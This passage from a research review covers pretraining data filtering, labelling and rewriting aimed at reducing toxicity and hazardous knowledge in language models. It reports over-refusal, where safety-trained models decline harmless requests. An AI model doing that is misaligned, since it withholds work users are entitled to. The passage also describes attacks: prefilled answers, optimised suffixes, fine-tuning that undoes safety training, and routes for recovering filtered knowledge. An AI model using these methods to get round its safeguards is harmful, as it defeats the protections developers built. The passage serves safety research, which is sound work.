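*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) measured how removing text from the training data affects a model, which the audits of text filters had not done. The DeepMind team trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, with its blocklist already applied, and on versions filtered further with Perspective. Their very strict thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

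The strictest filter cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 44% to 17% when the opening was harmless. But the model predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic.

Filtering harmed predictions for some groups more than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, its loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups in the test, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for that text worsened most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in White-aligned English (losses of 5.53 and 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

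Loss can also hide a bias. Suppose a filter keeps every document with a probability of at least ε. In the notation used earlier, the filtered distribution is q(x) = k(x)p(x)/Z. Since k(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, q(x) is at least ε · p(x). The loss on a document of n tokens can therefore rise by at most

−ln ε / n

per token. Imagine a filter that keeps 1% of the texts about actresses and all other texts. For a text of 500 tokens, the loss of a model that matched the filtered distribution perfectly would rise by at most 4.6/500, or about 0.009 per token. That is barely noticeable, yet without a prompt the model would write about actresses up to 100 times less often. Welbl and colleagues prove this limit for filters that choose among a model's finished outputs, and they warn that similar concerns apply to filtered training text. A small gap in loss is thus weak evidence that a model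 treats groups equally, while a large gap is a real sign of harm.

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the models' output. The raters agreed with Perspective that filtering had made it less toxic overall, but after strong filtering they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" occurred in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Even after filtering, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of tweet openings in African American English than to those in White-aligned English, but the raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

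Correcting a model after pretraining can harm the same groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four corrections to a version of GPT-2, including further training on non-toxic comments and a classifier that steered the model's output. The steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled examples behind all four methods. Many toxic comments are about minorities, and labellers often mistake unfamiliar dialect for abuse, so a classifier learns to associate both minority mentions and dialect with toxicity.

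### Adding text from 4chan on purpose

Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs some toxic training text to recognise toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether better recognition also makes a model easier to correct. They used C4 as clean text and posts from a notoriously abusive board on the forum 4chan as toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. They trained two models, each with about a billion parameters, on 20 to 26 billion tokens of each mixture.

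Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|,

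where v(i) and v(j) are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If it is 0.8, moving the activations one unit along the first direction also moves them 0.8 units along the other. An attempt to suppress toxicity would then disturb an unrelated concept.

The researchers tested this in a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. No arrangement of the concepts can bring the largest entanglement below √(8/44), or about 0.43. Concepts with few training examples had especially high entanglement. As the researchers added examples, their entanglement fell towards that of the other concepts, about 0.8.

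For the language models, the researchers trained probes, simple linear classifiers that classify text as toxic or harmless from the activations in one small part of the network. They did not measure entanglement itself because nobody knows how many concepts such a model has. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. This difference is small, but the model with 4chan text also had more parts with especially accurate probes, which a correction can target.

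Li and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. They instructed the model in the prompt to be respectful, and they tried steering, which shifts the activations in the 30 most suitable parts of the network away from toxicity as the model writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of openings, and the loss on ordinary web text.

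| Correction | Clean text: ToxiGen | Clean text: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
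| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares.

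Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores, but it raised the loss of the 4chan model from 2.62 to 3.23. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model both gave a loss of nearly 2.9. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The results for weak steering and DPO are more persuasive because toxicity fell on both sets with almost no increase in loss. DPO also matters more in practice because it is closer to how companies train chatbots.

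Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With so few prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Remove it, or keep it and correct later

Li and colleagues say their experiment definitively answers whether to filter toxic text. One small model family and one forum are too little evidence for that claim, but their argument is reasonable. Post-training seems to suppress toxic output without erasing the ability to produce it. If developers can't remove that ability, the model may as well represent toxicity clearly enough that post-training can target it. Longpre and colleagues similarly advise developers to give priority during pretraining to the model's ability to recognize toxicity, because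 later methods can restrain what it writes.

The shallowness of correction is also a reason to train on clean text. Li and colleagues cite work in which further fine-tuning largely undid a model's safety training, even when nobody intended it to. If the correction is removed from a model trained on 4chan text, the model is more toxic than it would have been if its developer had used clean text. That risk matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters, since anyone can then fine-tune it. It matters less when a company runs the model on its own servers and controls the post-training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) adds that cleaning the corpus once reduces the work of alignment later.

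Filtering may also work better for some targets than for others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) contrasts toxicity with scientific knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of a model. The paper cites two studies, one by Li and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less resistant to adversarial prompts after safety training. One suggested reason is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model can also assemble an insult from ordinary words more easily than it can work out a laboratory technique that its training text doesn't describe.

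The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest because they are discussing different text. Li and colleagues added posts from one abusive 4chan board to a corpus that a blocklist had already cleaned. A toxicity filter removes whatever a classifier flags, which includes novels and harmless pages about gay people. The case for keeping those novels and pages does not depend on whether 4chan posts make a model easier to steer. Li and colleagues' results don't support leaving a corpus unfiltered either, since 10% was the best share in their experiment and more made the corrected model worse. Most developers remove only a little text. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining still relies on simple rules that exclude particular web addresses or explicit profanity.

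### What small models and toxicity scores leave open

GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as the models in these experiments, and some effects of training data change with model size. Longpre and colleagues also trained models with 20 million parameters on text from different years. A one-year mismatch lowered the performance of these models by only 0.08 points on average, a fifth of the drop in the larger models. A researcher with only the small models would have concluded that the date of the text hardly matters. Other effects that look weak at 1.5 billion parameters could also be stronger in larger models, and a strong effect might fade in a model with enough capacity to learn from rare examples.

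Tests on small models don't reliably show how datasets will rank for larger ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, compared how the same datasets ranked when used to train small and larger models. At standard settings, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. Lowering the small models' learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, made the rankings agree better.

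Longpre and colleagues had the resources to run most of their experiments only once, and they tested question answering after fine-tuning, not with prompts alone. Today's chatbots also get far more post-training than any of these models. The experiments therefore show that filtering toxic text can weaken recognition and that some toxic text can help correction. They can't show which threshold is right for a current model, or how much of either effect remains after its post-training.

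The toxicity scores are a separate problem, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 since 2020, although the text was the same. They also rescored the existing output of 37 models in a public ranking, and 24 changed rank, including an OpenAI model that rose from 35th to 23rd. Longpre and colleagues did most of their scoring within a short period, which makes comparisons within their study more reliable, but not comparisons with other studies.

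Retraining doesn't explain all of the errors. When the same program filters the training text and grades the output, its filtering mistakes look like improvements in the model. If it wrongly flags harmless pages about gay people, the filter removes them, the model mentions gay people less often, and its toxicity score improves. Only human raters can catch this, but Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both relied on Perspective alone to grade what their models wrote. Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements with Perspective after 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

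## Removing hazardous knowledge from the training text

Hazardous technical knowledge may be easier to keep out of a model than toxicity, because it consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Some developers therefore try to keep a model from learning a subject at all, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, instead of teaching it to decline questions about that subject.

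The difference between lacking hazardous knowledge and refusing to share it matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because fine-tuning can undo refusal training. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 warns that a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be little help to an attacker even if it complied with every request.

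### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this idea. In it, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford tried to remove the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

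The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted scientific terms that rarely appear elsewhere from about 15,000 papers on the target subject. A program then searched the training text for these terms. The 91.6% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of them went into the training set without further checks.

A classifier, a small language model trained on 198,000 labelled documents, can then examine the remaining 8.4%. Nearly all the researchers' examples of hazardous text were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite these as lectures, articles and exams to teach the classifier to recognise the subject in other forms. The classifier can keep a page that uses a listed word in a harmless context, such as advice to cover your cough. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train one model.

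The share of documents the filter removes depends heavily on its settings. In the midtraining data, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0% when a 1% probability of hazardous content was enough for removal, and to 2.0% when the threshold was 50%.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM. They trained the filtered models on a little of their text twice, so that every model trained for equally long.

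### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is seriously flawed as a test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer, adjusted for length, without showing it the options together.

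| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
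| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately. But when the options were shown, filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The remaining margin may come from general biology knowledge or from tricks for eliminating wrong options, and the table cannot show which.

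The filters did little damage to scores on the general tests, which include MMLU. The strictest filter lowered the average by half a percentage point. Two of the other filters raised it by more than one point, mostly because of a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why removing biology text should help with that, so the gain may reflect variation between training runs, which could also hide a small loss.

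### Fine-tuning and open-book questions

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The models learned some of the material but still scored well below the original unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Before any fine-tuning, it suppressed the target knowledge about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous subject quickly made it ineffective. The filtered models' scores did not change, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

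*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Anyone able to run the first hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which would deter an amateur more than a well-funded organisation.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They lacked particular facts but could still read a scientific text and apply it. An attacker could exploit this by connecting such a model to a search engine.

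Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the midtraining text, expecting it to make the models harder to retrain. Instead, it often raised the models' scores on the target subject. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions.

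### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless passages along with hazardous ones, and it misses the occasional hazardous sentence in a document about something else. GPT-2 similarly learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages, even though non-English pages had been filtered out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that removes individual tokens.

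Normally, every token in a document counts equally towards the loss. A token filter gives token i a weight w(i), so that the loss for the document becomes

L = −Σ w(i) log m(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i − 1)).

A token filter gives tokens about the unwanted subject a training weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. A document filter has to give every token in a document the same weight. If a news report of 1,000 tokens includes 50 about a disease, a document filter must either discard the 950 harmless tokens or train the model on the 50 about the disease. A token filter can remove those 50 and keep the rest.

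Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering out unwanted tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model can't read them. This makes the text less coherent but leaves less for the model to learn from.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

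Labelling tokens is hard because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, which let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only the word "catheter".

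This method took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier combines one model that reads left to right with another that reads right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. With 224 million parameters in each model, it reached an F1 score of 89% on web text.

Rathi and Radford varied the share of removed tokens from 3% to 50% when training models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

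The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The models also wrote much worse answers to common health questions, and token filtering reduced the correctness of these answers by a factor of at least ten. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that has not learned a subject may therefore give a fluent but false answer instead of indicating that it lacks the knowledge.

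### Measuring the effect in lost compute

Rathi and Radford also expressed the effect of filtering as lost computing power. The slowdown is C / C′, where C is the compute used to train the filtered model and C′ is the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. They calculated C′ by measuring how an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls as its training compute grows.

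For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown relative to unfiltered models was over 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Both slowdowns increased with model size.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is easier to picture as a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about √7,000, or 84, times smaller. The filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 21 million parameters would. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, so the figure seems to rely on extrapolating below the measured range. The 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model with about 330 million parameters, which is well within that range.

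Undoing the filter does not take 7,000 times as much work. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model, and did the same with models treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. At the largest size, this took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the subject.

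### What happens when the labels are poor

A filter for a real hazard would have to work with imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford simulated this by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were many.

A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. However, the strictest filters made the models worse at everything.

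The labels also don't need to be very detailed. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the passage it came from. A token classifier trained on these rough labels filtered almost as well as the original. In another test, a large token classifier trained on labels from a much smaller one became more accurate than the smaller one, while a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate.

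### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

If a filtered model invents medical answers, its developer may still want to train it to refuse medical questions. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, which suggests that filtering could make refusal training harder. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests.

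The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests poorly, and refused both almost equally often, with slightly fewer refusals of ordinary requests.

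Rathi and Radford attribute the good result for token removal to medicine being a subject rather than a tone. A model that has seen little medical text can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar, but toxic text consists largely of familiar words used in a different way. Consistent with this, the filtered models could still distinguish medicine from other subjects but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out two hazardous subjects may therefore find it hard to set different rules for them.

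### What the companies disclose

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. The filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

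The experiment also showed that testing only the classifier can be misleading. The best of six classifiers, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the Anthropic team used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly raised the hazardous score, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. The team had tested the classifiers on documents written by language models, which probably differed too much from real web pages. Chen and colleagues do not state whether Anthropic filters its released models in this way.

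OpenAI filtered weapons-related text out of the training data for GPT-4o. The model card for its later, open-weight GPT-OSS models describes filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, also in 2025, no company had published its filtering method, the amount of text it removed or a precise measure of the effect. Stella Biderman, a researcher on the paper, told Fortune that companies keep these details secret because of competition and copyright risks.

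In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material related to hacking from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It failed twice as many tasks as that version but still did better than its predecessor.

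The model may have kept so much ability because of when the filter was applied. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If so, it may have learned a good deal about hacking before Moonshot removed anything. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on a set of simulated computer networks.

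### Dual use and separate versions

Much hazardous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and a filter removes it for everyone, whatever their purpose. A vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses spread, and a programmer has to understand a security flaw to repair it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help organisations inspect and secure their own software.

Good scores on general tests don't settle this objection. *Deep Ignorance* left virology and medical genetics out of its measure of harmless biology because they overlap so much with the hazardous subject, but a virologist would count a loss there as damage. Anthropic's team found that an overly aggressive filter reduced performance most in chemistry and biology.

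Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument but consider it safer than relying on today's post-training safeguards. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the full knowledge. The company would not have to train the second version from scratch, because most of the filter's effect comes early in training and it could add the missing subject later at a reasonable cost. They expect that adding the subject would remain quite expensive for an attacker.

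*Deep Ignorance* suggests a cheaper arrangement that relies on the weakness its open-book test exposed. A filtered model can use information in its prompt, so a company could connect it to a specialised database only for trusted users. Both proposals suit companies that run models on their own servers. If a company publishes the full version's parameters, it can no longer control who uses them, and anyone can connect an open-weight filtered model to their own database.

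### Whether the ignorance lasts in more capable models

More capable models might infer the knowledge that a filter removed. One reader argued in a discussion of *Deep Ignorance* on the forum LessWrong that a model could reconstruct hazardous knowledge from general physics and chemistry, using the same reasoning that makes it useful for other tasks. Image generators can already combine safe elements into unsafe pictures, though laboratory techniques are harder to guess. The experiments with filtered text used small models that did not reason at length, so they cannot show what a current model could reconstruct.

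Rathi and Radford accept that the benefit of filtering may shrink again in very large models, which could learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that has to work out the missing knowledge step by step produces more text for monitoring systems to examine. However, an attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid that monitoring.

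O'Brien (2026), first author on *Deep Ignorance*, now worries that the paper made filtering look too good. In 2025 he played down the risk of an attacker supplying information in the prompt, because an attacker with a search engine could read the same documents. By autumn 2026 he no longer found this convincing. AI agents running his experiments around the clock had helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program, so a model may also greatly help an attacker who already has the documents. He considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and wants their developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning the filtered subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt.

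## Labelling, rewriting and adding text instead of deleting it

A filter that deletes text also removes whatever a model could have learned from it, such as how to recognise abuse. Developers can instead label the text, rewrite it, or add text of their own to outweigh it. Researchers have tried all three during pretraining, and Anthropic has used related methods on Claude models after pretraining.

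### Good and bad marks

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe a method they call conditional training. They split their training documents into sentences, or into lines for computer code, and used a program to score each segment. They put a "good" mark before segments that passed a threshold and a "bad" mark before nearly all the others. The model learned to predict the marks along with the text, so it learned what both kinds of segment look like. To generate text, the researchers supplied the good mark and blocked the bad one.

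Bayes' rule shows what such a model should write. If p(good|x, y) is the probability that continuation y of prompt x has a good mark, then

p(y|x, good) = p(good|x, y)p(y|x) / p(good|x).

This is the formula for a filter, q(y|x) = k(x, y)p(y|x)/K(x), with p(good|x, y) as the keep rate k(x, y). In the earlier example, a filter kept 660 of 1,000 forum pages, which had 700 helpful replies and 300 insults. If the scoring program marks the same 90% of helpful replies and 10% of insults as good, insults make up 4.5% of the continuations after a good mark, the same share as after filtering. After a bad mark, they make up 270 of 340, or 79%.

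In the ideal case, then, marking and filtering lead to the same output. Marking lets the model train on all 1,000 pages instead of 660. The model can also learn from a thread in which somebody answers an insult calmly, because the insult gets a bad mark and the answer a good one, whereas a filter for whole documents must keep or drop the entire thread. But marking doesn't correct the scoring program's mistakes, so the model will seldom write the kinds of harmless sentence that the program wrongly marks as bad, even though it has trained on them.

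### Marking compared with filtering and fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. They pursued three aims separately: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following Python's official style guide. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the same text, and filtered models on only the documents with the best average scores, repeated to keep the amount of training equal.

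Without a prompt, the ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well and gave the best scores for Python style. But for personal information and Python style, filtering moved the model's output further from that of a much more capable OpenAI model than any other method did. The researchers take this as a sign of lost ability. The conditionally trained models were slightly better than the ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at solving programming problems. The filtered model matched the ordinary one on those problems when it had 100 attempts at each.

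In the same experiment, two reweighting methods that gave more weight to higher-scoring segments only slightly reduced unwanted output and clearly reduced the model's ability. These methods still train the model to imitate bad text, though less strongly, and they don't label that text, so the model has no signal for when not to imitate it.

To compare marking with later correction, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally on half or nine tenths of the text and added marks only to the rest. The model trained with marks throughout produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when the marks covered only the last half of training and 2.3 when they covered only the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning, so the comparison favoured late correction. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning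 but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

The models remained open to attack. Another language model wrote prompts designed to elicit bad output and improved them over ten rounds, and every model's scores were still getting worse at the end. The same program marked the training text and graded the output, a weakness also found in measurements of toxicity filters. The detector for personal information counted all names of places and organisations as personal, so some of the reduction was probably in harmless text.

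### Rewriting harmful pages

Marking harmful text leaves its wording unchanged. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote much of it instead. They had language models and a smaller classifier score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and used the higher score when two methods disagreed. A model from Meta then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts or conversations that explain what is harmful about the subject. In one example, a web page offering a picture of a postcard of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

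The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request. They also inserted a warning tag at random at about 5% of positions in unsafe text. When a model trained on these tags generates text, a program can consider several possible continuations at once and drop the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

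The models had 1.7 billion parameters. All of them went through the same kind of post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, hardly any complied with such requests. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
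| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags that steer generation | 8.4% |

Training on safe pages alone made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text can't learn how to respond to it, which fits the finding that models trained on less toxic text recognise toxicity less well. Each later step added text and lowered the rate. The tags had their full effect only when they were in the pretraining text. Introducing them only in post-training left the rate at about 30%.

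Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that merely sound harmful. In *Beyond Safe Data*, however, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the published model prompts with precise instructions about format and length. It followed 13% of them correctly, compared with 27% for their own ordinary model, which had trained on a sixth as much text. They attribute the gap to the published model refusing harmless requests.

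### When to introduce the rewritten text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses the same data and model size to test whether training should include harmful subjects from the start. The researchers trained each model on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model on the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the beginning. They trained others only on safe pages for the first 20%, the first 60% or all of the tokens.

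With ordinary generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. When the warning tags steered generation, starting at the beginning was best for direct requests, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means, but starting at 20% or 60% was still best against prompts with an automatically optimised ending.

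Models that started on the new material later were also trained on less of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Quantity alone can't explain the results, since more of the material did not always make a model safer. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, but they did not test this.

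Rewriting may also have preserved knowledge. The model trained with the rewritten pages from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. Their average scores on seven tests of ability were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

### Safety judgements in ordinary text

Removing every harmful statement may not be enough if a model can work out the missing ones. Li and colleagues tested this in an invented medical world, where they controlled every fact. They treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects. They treated the reverse, which starts from heart failure and names a drug that causes it, as harmful. They deleted all such reverse statements and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest.

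After post-training, the model refused direct harmful questions, but it named a correct drug in 30.6% of cases when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had evidently learned to reverse the acceptable statements. Deleting every statement about a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but correct answers to safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Simple rewriting of the harmful statements didn't help. The experiment shows how a model can recover what a filter removed, although the percentages don't apply to real medical text, which is much less regular than this invented world.

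An alternative method divides ordinary web text into segments of up to about 100 words, uses a small classifier to judge whether each one is safe, and inserts the judgement after it. An "unsafe" judgement also names the kind of harm and is followed by an end-of-document marker. Conditional training puts a label before the text, so the model learns to write text that fits the label. Placing the judgement after the text instead teaches the model to judge what it has just written and to stop if the judgement is "unsafe".

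In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They inserted judgements during pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered under two kinds of attack.

| Judgements inserted in | Attacker supplies the opening of the answer | Attacker adds an optimised ending to the request |
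|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Judgements in the pretraining text had no benefit on their own, but they made the same post-training considerably more effective. They also raised the share of unsafe answers that the model recognised from 80% to 91%, with slightly more false alarms. The model trained on these judgements averaged 46.8% on general tests, close to the ordinary model's 47.6%.

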